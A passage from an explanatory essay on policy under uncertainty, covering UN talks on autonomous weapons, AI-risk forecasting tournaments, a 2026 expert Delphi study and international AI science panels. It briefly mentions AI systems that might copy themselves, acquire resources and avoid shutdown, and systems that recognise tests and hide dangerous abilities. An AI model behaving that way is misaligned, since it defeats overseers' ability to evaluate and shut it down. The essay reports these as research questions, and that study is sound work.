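Others think a ban is premature, according to Huxiu, which also reports that no government has yet outlawed the research by statute. The case for waiting is reasonable. Nobody has seen a mirror microbe survive in soil or in an animal, so the danger is entirely inferred. Mirror-image molecules may also make useful drugs, because the body breaks them down slowly. Scientists might avoid working on these molecules if they feared that officials would treat the work as a step towards making a mirror organism.

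The American ban is narrower than that fear suggests. The footnote mentions only the "creation of mirror organisms", and the policy excludes outcomes that experts consider possible but highly unlikely. A chemist making a mirror-image protein should be able to keep her grant, so a sentence saying this in the guidance would reassure her more than the short footnote does.

An early ban also disrupts less here than it did for influenza research. No company sells mirror microbes, no laboratory has to close, and the drugs don't require a living organism. Gardiner's conditions for worst-case reasoning fit better than they did for modified crops, since there are no reliable probabilities, few people would miss the organism, and the worst outcome could be unbearable. Some scientists still dispute whether that outcome is realistic, but none of those arguing for mirror organisms already has one in the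 laboratory, as Fouchier had his virus in 2015. The ban covers only federal money, so a privately funded laboratory could still try to make a mirror organism.

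## Autonomous weapons, 2014–2026: negotiation under a consensus rule

In 2026 the American government decided on its own to stop funding the virus experiments it considered most dangerous, although many scientists objected. No government can set weapons rules for other countries, so states have to negotiate those rules. Since 2014 they have discussed autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person approving each strike. A drone isn't autonomous if a remote pilot chooses its target, but a similar drone could be if software chose the target.

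### How the convention decides

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. Its restrictions are in separate protocols on mines, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and a few other subjects. Each protocol binds only the states that accept it.

The convention's 128 parties work under a consensus rule, so any one of them can block a text. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* points out that any deal was therefore likely to be limited to weak terms that every party could accept. If each party independently had a 99% chance of accepting a proposal, the chance that nobody objected would be 0.99¹²⁸, or about 28%. Governments often move in blocs, which would improve the odds, but a proposal with nearly universal support can still fail.

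A state that dislikes a protocol could decline to join it, but objecting also stops other states from adopting the protocol within the convention. The state may have good reason to object, because a ban that its allies accept can complicate joint operations and stigmatize the weapon even among armies that never signed.

### From expert meetings to an agreed text

The parties held informal expert meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016, then set up a Group of Governmental Experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Despite the name, its members speak for their governments. In 2019 they agreed on eleven general principles, including that the laws of war apply to these weapons and that humans remain responsible for using them. A Review Conference in 2021 ended without a mandate to negotiate anything more specific.

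In 2023 all the parties agreed to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", as quoted in a Dutch diplomatic statement, *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*. The instrument could be a treaty or a set of voluntary guidelines, so governments could work on its contents without conceding their positions on whether it should be legally binding.

The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, kept revising a single draft. The December 2025 version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), recorded provisional agreement on what counts as an autonomous weapon, though nothing was final until the whole text was agreed. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025) reports that in September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate from the draft. The number passed 70 in March 2026, after a group of African states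 joined the call, according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition campaigning for a treaty, counted 66 parties to the convention among them, just over half the membership.

The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, as the chair later told a United Nations meeting. Reaching consensus required concessions. The news agency RBC-Ukraine reports that American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours amending the draft and removed a requirement that a person check targets identified by AI before a strike.

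### What the governments wanted

The United States, Russia and Israel argue that existing humanitarian law is sufficient, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026). That law already requires armies to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid disproportionate harm to civilians. The United States therefore preferred voluntary guidelines. Russia did not state its position publicly before the conference, but it had resisted binding rules in the past. Campaigners think the United States and Russia simply want fewer limits on developing the weapons.

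States seeking a treaty reply that the weapons pose new problems. The person who activates one may not know what it will hit, or when or where, which makes it harder to obey existing law and to hold anyone responsible. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, also complained that technology was moving faster than diplomacy.

The Red Cross (ICRC) shares the concern about unpredictability. It wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects nobody can adequately foresee or control, and to restrict the rest. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the conference that letting machines kill on their own would cross "a moral red line", according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*. In 2023 he and the ICRC's president had called for a binding treaty by the end of 2026.

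China's position is less clear. China supports a binding instrument only "when conditions have matured", a stance that the researcher Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde describes as calculated ambiguity in Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The parties met in Geneva on Monday 16 November for a conference they hold every five years. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day by demanding that observers speak only at the end. It expected one observer, the European Union, to criticise its war in Ukraine. No other state backed the demand, but under the consensus rule one state's objection was enough. Several formal meetings were cancelled because of the dispute, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

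Several proposals were on the table. The outcome, in the last row, came shortly before five on Saturday morning.

| Proposal | Time allowed | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | One year | Binding |
| Chair of the conference | Two years | Binding |
| Britain, France and Germany | Not reported | Left open |
| United States | Five years | Not binding |
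| Adopted on 21 November | Two years | Left open |

The parties instructed the expert group to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" during 2027 and 2028. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) reports that Russia had refused to accept the word "negotiate". According to the Turkish broadcaster Anews, the group will also recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether it should become a binding protocol. The parties would then have to adopt any protocol by consensus.

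Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and stressed that a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate one. Both descriptions are accurate, because the parties had agreed for the first time to develop an instrument rather than its elements, but had not agreed on whether it would be legally binding.

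By the middle of the week, Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). If all 98 were parties, they made up more than three-quarters of the membership. The ozone treaty lets two-thirds of its parties tighten controls on chemicals already listed, and a similar rule in Geneva would probably have led to a negotiating mandate.

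### Doubt or interest?

The group's members could agree on the elements in September because their instructions let them avoid the question of legal force. The same governments had to address that question in November, and they disagreed. Their experts had no further finding that would have settled it.

People disagree about the facts, including how reliable these weapons are and whether fully autonomous ones are already in use. Georgia Haines, a legal adviser at the ICRC, thinks they are very likely to misidentify targets because they cannot understand context as people do. An engineer might answer that better software will make fewer mistakes than a frightened soldier. But no delegation seems to have named a test result that would change its vote, and China has not said what would count as mature conditions. Governments developing the weapons also have less reason to hurry, since they can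 continue under existing law while the talks last.

By the mid-1990s surgeons had treated thousands of people who had stepped on landmines, and nobody seriously doubted what the weapon did. The parties to the convention still could not agree to ban it, and in 1996 they adopted only tighter restrictions. The consensus rule can therefore stop a ban even when the evidence is clear. Uncertainty about autonomous weapons may make governments more anxious to keep their options open, but military interests and the consensus rule explain the delay in those talks better than scientific doubt does.

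### What the consensus rule did allow: blinding lasers

The year before, in October 1995, the parties had managed to adopt a protocol banning lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. The ICRC had been holding meetings of medical and military experts on the subject since 1989, and Sweden had pressed for a ban. The United States had been developing lasers that could damage eyes, but changed its policy shortly before the vote.

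Hardly any army had blinding lasers in service, so few officers had plans that depended on them. The protocol also let armies use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, even if these sometimes blinded someone by accident. Most armies already had mines, and the same conference could not agree on them.

A ban on autonomous weapons could be equally narrow, for example by covering only those that target people. But armies expect far more from autonomy than they did from blinding lasers. Autonomy would let a drone keep attacking when the enemy jams its radio link, and the war in Ukraine has made that ability valuable. It may already be too late to ban these weapons before anyone depends on them.

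### Ways around a veto

Governments that cannot win consensus in Geneva can take a proposal to the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough. Its First Committee, which deals with disarmament and includes every UN member, has voted on autonomous weapons each autumn since 2023.

| First Committee vote | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 |
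| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 |
| October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 |

The 2023 resolution mainly asked the Secretary-General to collect views, while the one adopted on 29 October 2026 urged states to negotiate rules. Support therefore held up even though the request was stronger. The United States voted yes in 2023 but joined Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus in voting no in 2026. China, Iran and Saudi Arabia were among the states that abstained.

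These resolutions are not binding, but the Assembly can also open treaty negotiations or adopt a finished treaty. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a conference that required consensus. Its supporters took the same text to the Assembly, which adopted it a few days later by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions.

Willing states can also hold their own conference. After the weak result on mines in 1996, Canada invited governments to return the following year to sign a complete ban. They negotiated it in Oslo under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote. The United States wanted exceptions, including one for Korea, and withdrew when the others refused. In December 1997, about fourteen months after the invitation, 122 states signed the treaty.

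Norway did much the same for cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. Its process began in February 2007, after another attempt to get a negotiating mandate in Geneva failed, and 107 states adopted a ban in May 2008. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch may have had this case in mind when she said in Geneva that states could agree on a treaty in 15 months, and rejected the five years that Washington proposed.

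### Do such treaties bind the wrong states?

The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel have joined neither treaty. A sceptic can object that the bans disarm the countries least likely to misuse the weapons.

The mine ban influenced some states outside it. The United States had stopped exporting antipersonnel mines in 1992 and hardly used them for decades after the 1991 Gulf War. Legal trade in the weapon nearly disappeared, and the number of countries making it fell from about fifty to about a dozen. The treaty didn't cause all of this restraint, since some of it began earlier, but companies had fewer customers once most governments had promised not to buy.

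Cluster munitions are a weaker example. In July 2008, weeks after governments adopted the ban, the Pentagon promised that by the end of 2018 it would stop using types that left more than 1% of their bomblets unexploded. It abandoned the deadline in 2017. The last American manufacturer of cluster munitions had announced in 2016 that it would stop making them.

War weakened much of this restraint. Russia has used both weapons extensively in Ukraine since 2022. Ukraine has also fired cluster munitions. The United States began supplying it with them in 2023 and with antipersonnel mines in late 2024. The taboo seems to have deterred states that had little need for the weapons, but not armies that thought they might lose without them.

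Five countries that border Russia then left one or both treaties, citing the threat from it. Lithuania's withdrawal from the cluster munition treaty took effect in March 2025. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the mine treaty that December, followed by Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. Ukraine, also a member of the mine treaty, announced in 2025 that it was suspending its obligations. The treaty has no provision for suspension, and a country at war cannot complete a withdrawal until the war ends.

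These departures are the best evidence for the objection, because the states that left were those most exposed to Russia, which had never joined. Most members stayed, including many with little reason to expect an invasion. The same states would probably leave an autonomous weapons treaty that Russia had not joined, if they signed it at all.

An outside treaty would also be harder to enforce through public shame than a ban on landmines. Anyone who finds a landmine can photograph it and often identify the maker. A drone that chose its own target may look exactly like one whose pilot chose the target, since the difference can lie in the software. The treaty could still bind many of the countries that buy such weapons or supply parts for them, but its members would have trouble proving that a non-member had broken the taboo.

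### The case for keeping the veto

The consensus rule keeps the main military powers in the negotiations. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel all accepted the tighter restrictions on mines that the convention's parties adopted in 1996, but not the ban. A modest rule that these armies obey might protect more civilians than a strict one that doesn't apply to them.

A veto can also protect the supporters of a strict rule. In 2011 the United States and other large holders of cluster munitions proposed a protocol prohibiting only those made before 1980. About fifty states objected that this would give legal approval to newer ones, and the proposal failed. Without the consensus rule, the parties might have adopted a text that undercut the 2008 ban.

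There is some evidence that the consensus rule encouraged compromise in 2026. According to a Guardian report relayed by Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, diplomats said that the American delegation had looked for a text everyone could accept, and they accused Russia of deliberate obstruction. The rule works tolerably when a government wants a weak agreement, but it provides no way around a government that is content with no agreement at all. Human Rights Watch (2026) complained before the conference that some states had been "weaponizing" consensus for years.

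Supporters' ability to leave the Geneva talks may help. A government that blocks everything there risks a treaty being written elsewhere without it, as happened to the United States with landmines. The threat is more credible if supporters prepare to act on it. They already have an agreed set of elements and 163 votes in the General Assembly, so they could ask it to open negotiations if the Geneva group reaches 2028 without a binding text. They would then have to decide whether to restore the human check on targets, which they gave up in September to keep Russia and the United States on board.

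## Forecasts of AI risk: attempts to bring divided experts together

No delegation in Geneva seems to have named a finding that would change its vote on autonomous weapons. Researchers studying the dangers of advanced AI have asked individual experts much the same thing, namely what would change their minds. These experts had no treaty to block and could sometimes earn money by persuading each other. Most still kept their opinions, but the researchers learned fairly precisely what the experts disagreed about.

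### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It recruited 89 experts on threats such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, and 80 superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accurate predictions over periods of up to two years. The forecasts closed a month before ChatGPT was released.

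The participants worked in four stages and could revise their forecasts as they went:

1. Everyone made forecasts alone.
2. Experts discussed their forecasts in teams with other experts, and superforecasters with other superforecasters.
3. The organisers combined the two kinds of team.
4. Each mixed team read a summary of another team's forecasts and reasons.

Forecasting contests normally pay for accuracy, but no one could be paid for correctly predicting human extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* explains that the organisers instead paid bonuses to people who wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted the other participants' forecasts.

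The table gives each group's median forecast for 2100. A "catastrophe" meant the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years. The figures for AI come from The Economist, as quoted in Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?*

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.1% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
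| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |

The institute found that the gap between experts and superforecasters, measured in percentage points, was widest on AI and narrowest on nuclear war. For extinction, however, the ratios were similar. The AI experts' estimate was about eight times the superforecasters', and the nuclear experts' estimate, 0.55%, was about seven times the superforecasters' 0.074%. The experts may therefore have differed from the superforecasters in their whole approach to extinction, not only in what they knew about AI. People who gave high estimates for one threat also tended to give high estimates for the others.

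### Why so few people changed their minds

After four months of discussion, neither side had changed the other's views much. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find this puzzling if the participants were carefully updating on evidence, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms their views, especially when nobody will check their forecasts for decades. In support, they report that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and that they overestimated how worried the others were.

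The first of these findings also has an innocent explanation, since people who think the danger begins when AI surpasses human abilities would expect a few ordinary years followed by a very bad one. The overestimates are harder to explain away, though they show that worried people misjudged their colleagues, not that they misjudged AI.

The institute also found that participants who were better at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of risk. This is only weak evidence that the lower estimates are right, because a person whose views are close to the group's average will find the group easier to predict.

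The format may explain some of the stubbornness. Participants who commented on the institute's announcement complained of slow written exchanges, hasty notes and mostly anonymous teammates. One said he often waited more than a week for a reply and by then had forgotten his own reasoning. Among the experts, 51% dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

The experts were not a random sample either, so the tournament can't show what AI researchers in general believed in 2022. About 42% of the experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which takes extinction risks unusually seriously.

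The estimates may depend on how the question is asked. In a separate survey of the public, people gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when asked for odds, such as 1 in 1,000, instead of percentages. An institute employee thought the tournament's participants were less susceptible, because most of the experts had already formed a view and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That seems likely, but even an effect a thousand times weaker would change an estimate by a factor of a thousand.

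### Scoring the short-term questions

By mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Its paper *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. Both did far better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters failed to beat the simple assumption that nothing would change. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts, a basic form of opinion pooling, improved on the typical individual by about one standard deviation.

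Both groups underestimated AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual results of three tests of AI systems and of the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (questions from many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
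| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These four results all reflect the same faster progress in AI, so together they should count for little more than one result, and no single result favours the experts by as much as 4 to 1. Multiplying their ratios gives about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour, but that would be valid only if the results were independent.

The experts did worse on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Experts in both fields had expected faster change than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen.

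One of the questions due in 2030 is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people across most mental work) exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. Since both groups underestimated AI on the questions scored so far, a government that plans around the middle of expert opinion should allow for having less time than the experts predict.

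The institute had hoped to use short-term accuracy to judge whose long-term forecasts to trust, but it found almost no correlation between participants' short-term accuracy and their long-term forecasts. The most accurate quarter of participants and the least accurate quarter held similar views about extinction.

### Cooke's method

That result also matters for a well-known way of combining experts. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed it at Delft in the Netherlands, and analysts have used it for dangers such as volcanic eruptions and nuclear accidents. It gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions. The procedure is as follows:

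1. Analysts write a set of "seed questions", often ten or more, whose answers they know or soon will. The experts don't know the answers.
2. For each question an expert gives three figures. She thinks the true value has a 5% chance of being below the first, a 50% chance of being below the second and a 95% chance of being below the third.
3. The analysts count how often the truth fell into each of the four intervals these figures create. For a well-calibrated expert, the long-run shares should be 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%.
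4. They calculate a calibration score, the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly by luck.
5. They multiply this by a second score that rewards narrow ranges, and ignore experts whose calibration is too poor.
6. The products become the experts' weights in a linear pool on the question that matters.

For step 4, let *N* be the number of seed questions, *s* the observed share in each interval and *p* the expected share. The analysts calculate

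2*N* × the sum of *s* ln(*s*/*p*) over the four intervals

and compare the result with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. Here are three invented experts who each answered 20 questions.

| Expert | Below the range | Lower half | Upper half | Above the range | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Second | 3 | 7 | 7 | 3 | 0.10 |
| Third | 6 | 4 | 4 | 6 | About 0.000001 |

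If their ranges were equally narrow, the first expert would get ten times as much weight as the second. The third expert's ranges missed the true value 12 times out of 20, so she would have almost no influence, however famous she was.

The method relies on seed questions that resemble the real question. Volcanologists can be tested on past eruptions, but no past case resembles losing control of an AI system more capable than people. Seed questions about AI tests would have favoured the tournament's experts, and questions about the cost of hydrogen would have favoured the superforecasters, but neither set would have shown who was right about extinction.

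Waiting for results would not help much either. Humanity's survival through this century would favour the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate of extinction risk over the experts' 3% by only about 1.03 to 1. More than a hundred such centuries would have to pass before the evidence reached 20 to 1.

### Asking opponents what would change their minds

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out what evidence would change their minds. According to its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, published in March 2024, the 22 participants were eleven domain experts who were concerned about AI and eleven sceptics, mostly superforecasters.

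The two groups forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse of civilisation from which humanity might not recover. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20% and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, which still left the concerned group's figure more than 160 times the sceptics'.

Lack of effort probably doesn't explain this. The median sceptic spent about 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant about 31, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well. This answers part of the criticism of the tournament, though 22 selected participants are a small sample.

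The participants then looked for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their forecasts. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The institute expected the answer to close about 5% of the gap, or one percentage point out of roughly twenty.

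An invented example shows why even a good question may do so little to bring experts together. Suppose a concerned expert thinks there is a 30% chance that testers will find this ability. Her forecast of catastrophe would rise from 20% to 27% if they found it and fall to 17% if they didn't. A sceptic thinks there is a 10% chance they will find it, and his forecast would rise from 0.12% to 1% if they did and fall to 0.02% if they didn't.

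| | Concerned expert | Sceptic | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 20% | 0.12% | 19.9 |
| Testers find the ability | 27% | 1% | 26 |
| They don't find it | 17% | 0.02% | 17 |

If a positive finding has a 20% chance, halfway between their estimates, the expected gap is 0.2 × 26 + 0.8 × 17 = 18.8 points. Answering the question would therefore narrow the gap by about 1.1 points on average. A positive finding would widen it to 26 points, even though the sceptic would then think a catastrophe eight times as likely as before.

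The two groups mostly wanted different evidence. The concerned participants' best questions were about alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The sceptics' best questions were about new lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. A study that answered one group's question might therefore not change the other group's views.

### The deeper disagreement

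The groups agreed on more than their headline forecasts suggest. The median probability that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically important mental work by 2100 was 88% among the concerned participants and 90% among the sceptics. The groups also gave similar chances, 40% for the concerned and 30% for the sceptics, that AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or very low human well-being within the next thousand years. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) describes the sceptics' long-run worry as one of the more thought-provoking results.

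The two groups disagreed much more about timing. The median concerned participant predicted that AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic predicted 2450. They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

These differences came from the groups' starting points. The sceptics began from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group began from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived. The concerned group was also more willing to trust an argument with many theoretical steps, whereas the sceptics wanted demonstrations. Geneticists and ecologists differed in a similar way in the Mexican maize dispute.

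Adversarial collaboration has worked better for some other disputes. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* describes a survey of scholars who had taken part in such projects. About 34% reported that someone's beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change and 41% said it was complicated. Some of them had learned when each side's theory held because they could run studies together, but experts cannot run a joint experiment on human extinction.

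### The 2026 Delphi study

A larger and more recent project, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 AI risks, ranging from fraud to AI systems that pursue their own goals. It was a Delphi study, a survey conducted in rounds and designed to let experts learn from each other without deferring to the most famous among them.

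In September 2025 the experts gave ratings and could add their reasons. In October they saw charts of everyone's ratings alongside the anonymous reasons, and could revise their own. They repeated this in November with the October results. About 79% completed all three rounds.

The experts rated how vulnerable seven kinds of people and organisations were to each risk, on a scale from 1 to 5. The study counted a rating as agreed if at least 90% of the experts were within one point of the median and more than 60% chose the median itself. (A supplement to the study gives 50% instead of 60%.) For example, if 50 experts rated the public's vulnerability to fraud, and 31 chose 5, 15 chose 4 and 4 chose 3, the median would be 5. The rating would count as agreed because 92% of the experts were within one point of the median and 62% chose it.

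Agreement was much more common at the top of the scale than in the middle. Of the ratings with a median of 5 ("extremely vulnerable"), 81% met the threshold for agreement, compared with 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable".

The scale probably explains part of this contrast. A median of 5 requires at least half the experts to have chosen 5, which nearly meets the second condition, whereas a median of 3 can come from experts spread evenly from 1 to 5. The first condition is easier to meet with a median of 3, because three scores lie within one point of 3 and only two lie within one point of 5. The 81% still means that the experts agreed about who is most exposed, mainly users of AI and the wider public, but the 14% is weaker evidence of real conflict over the rest.

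### Facts, values and the chance of catastrophe

Saeri and colleagues call disputes about vulnerability largely empirical, because better evidence could show who is exposed to a risk, and disputes about responsibility largely normative. For instance, experts disagreed about whether companies that supply computing power should answer for harm caused by AI systems interacting with each other. More data won't settle that question, because it depends on how much blame a distant cause deserves.

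One participant argued that holding developers responsible for discrimination by AI would be like punishing knife makers for stabbings, which would leave everyone with blunt knives. Another replied, in effect, that suppliers decide which safeguards are available and at what price, which is partly a factual claim. The survey's single rating of responsibility also combined who ought to act, who is able to act and who contributes to the harm. Only the first is clearly a question of values, so the ratings can't show how much of the disagreement was about values.

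On average, the study's experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if nobody took further measures against AI risks. They put dangerous capabilities, such as deception and weapons design, at 21.5%. With "pragmatic" measures, their estimate for dangerous capabilities fell to 12%, and all 24 risks stayed at 5% or above.

These figures are not comparable with the tournament's because the studies defined catastrophe differently. The Delphi study counted any event that caused more than a million deaths, a loss of $100 billion (less than the damage from Hurricane Katrina), or comparable harm to democracy or privacy. Earlier forecasting tournaments set the threshold at about 800 million deaths, and their estimates for 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%.

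Saeri and colleagues also warn that the percentages are averages of opinion from a panel with no record of accurate forecasting. They add that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues, that these experts rated only the risks they specialised in, and that the experts had to imagine what "pragmatic" measures would involve. If 18 risks each had an independent 10% chance of catastrophe, the probability of at least one occurring would be 85%, but Saeri and colleagues warn against drawing such a conclusion because they did not assess the joint probability and the catastrophes are probably correlated.

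The test of agreement did not apply to these probabilities, and experts differed sharply over the worst outcomes. The study suggests that adversarial collaboration might succeed where the Delphi rounds did not. The institute's experience in 2023 gives little reason to expect success on extinction risk, though the method could work better for fraud or cybercrime, where there are past losses to count.

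### Using a disagreement that remains

A government can look for measures that make sense under both groups' forecasts. Suppose a safety rule would cut the chance of extinction by a tenth. With about 8 billion people alive, the rule would save an expected 3 million lives if the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% is right, and 24 million if the AI experts' 3% is right. Both groups could support it if it cost little. Many of the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration considered even their own low forecasts worryingly high.

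This reasoning is weaker for rules that could do serious harm themselves. A long halt to AI development might delay useful medicines, and it could be justified if the risk is 3% but not if it is 0.38%. The calculation also depends on the forecasts being reliable. If the superforecasters' estimates had fallen a millionfold when they were asked for odds, as the public's did, the expected number of lives saved would be three.

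The cruxes can help officials decide which research to fund. Another record score on a mathematics test would do little to change the sceptics' minds, since they already expected AI to become very capable. Testing whether a system can copy itself and avoid shutdown would produce evidence that both groups said they would take seriously, even if it changed their views only slightly.

Disputes about responsibility need a different approach. Another round of the survey would not settle whether a cloud company should pay for damage caused by its customers' AI systems, so a legislature can decide that now.

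## Scientific panels and California's AI laws, 2024–2026: legislating on incomplete evidence

California's legislators were less free to leave their disagreements about AI unresolved than the forecasters who had debated it in 2022 and 2023, because companies kept releasing more capable systems and state law allowed it by default. In 2024 they passed a safety bill that the governor vetoed, and in 2025 they passed a milder one that he signed. Meanwhile, two international panels were assessing how much scientists knew about AI.

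### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026, as summarised by the law firm Wiggin, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI advances quickly but evidence about its risks, and about which remedies work, emerges slowly. Governments can act early on limited evidence and perhaps hold back useful innovation, or wait for better evidence and step in too late. In July the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) similarly warned that the evidence might arrive too late to use.

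Collingridge had worried mainly that people come to depend on a technology before they understand its effects. AI systems are also improving faster than the tests used to measure them. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions meant to be hard for AI, the best score rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. Once several systems answer nearly every question on a test correctly, it can no longer show which is more capable. Some systems may also have memorised published answers, and others may recognise a test and hide a dangerous ability. Developers design most safety tests and largely decide which results governments see.

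A government that only waits may therefore learn little. The UN panel calls the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable", and its suggested remedies include giving trusted outside evaluators deeper access and reporting incidents after release. Governments would probably have to require some of these.

### Two panels and their disagreements

The governments attending the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in England commissioned the *International AI Safety Report*. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) describes a panel of advisers nominated by 29 countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD. More than 100 experts contributed, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The experts had full discretion over the content, so governments could not veto findings.

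The experts record their disagreements in the text. The January 2025 edition, for instance, reported that some experts thought humans losing control of AI was implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention.

The General Assembly appointed the UN panel's 40 members for three years. They serve as individuals, not as representatives of their governments. Bengio co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The panel first met in March 2026 and published its preliminary report on 1 July, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online meetings. Its mandate excludes military uses, so the panel did not address autonomous weapons.

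The panel is supposed to document disagreement as well as consensus, and it does this partly by placing conflicting findings side by side. For example, in the United States, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI fell by roughly 15% relative to others, while Danish data showed almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages. The panel also lists questions it cannot yet answer with confidence, such as how much AI increases the risk of deliberately caused pandemics.

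The members affirm only a "broad consensus", and none has to endorse every point. This wording probably helped 40 people from very different countries finish in three months. But the report doesn't say which members had doubts or about what, so a legislator can't tell whether one member or fifteen had reservations about a particular warning. Andrew Lewis's minority report at Asilomar was more informative about who disagreed.

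The panel may inform policy but not prescribe it. UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who was not under that restriction, told governments at the launch, "do not wait" (UN News, 2026).

At an event in New York on 21 September 2026, several panel members discussed how experts should express alarm about AI. They were responding to Jacob Coxon, who had just left the AI company Anthropic and had said that developers believed AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks* reports that Joelle Barral, an executive at Google DeepMind, said that "investing in fear is not that helpful". Ressa complained that people talked as if AI would either kill everyone or hardly matter. Bengio wanted scientists to separate what they know from plausible extrapolation, where experts still disagree. He added that people who shout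 can expect others to shout back.

Barral's employer has an obvious interest in calmer language, but Bengio is among the scientists most worried about AI. At the July launch he had said that science could not guarantee that increasingly capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm, according to The Straits Times' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns*. His two remarks are compatible, since someone can be very worried about a danger and still be careful about how certain they say it is.

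### How much evidence should a law need?

In 2024 several American politicians, investors and academics called for "evidence-based" AI policy, many of them while opposing California's first safety bill. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in response that requiring too much evidence can delay the rules that would produce it.

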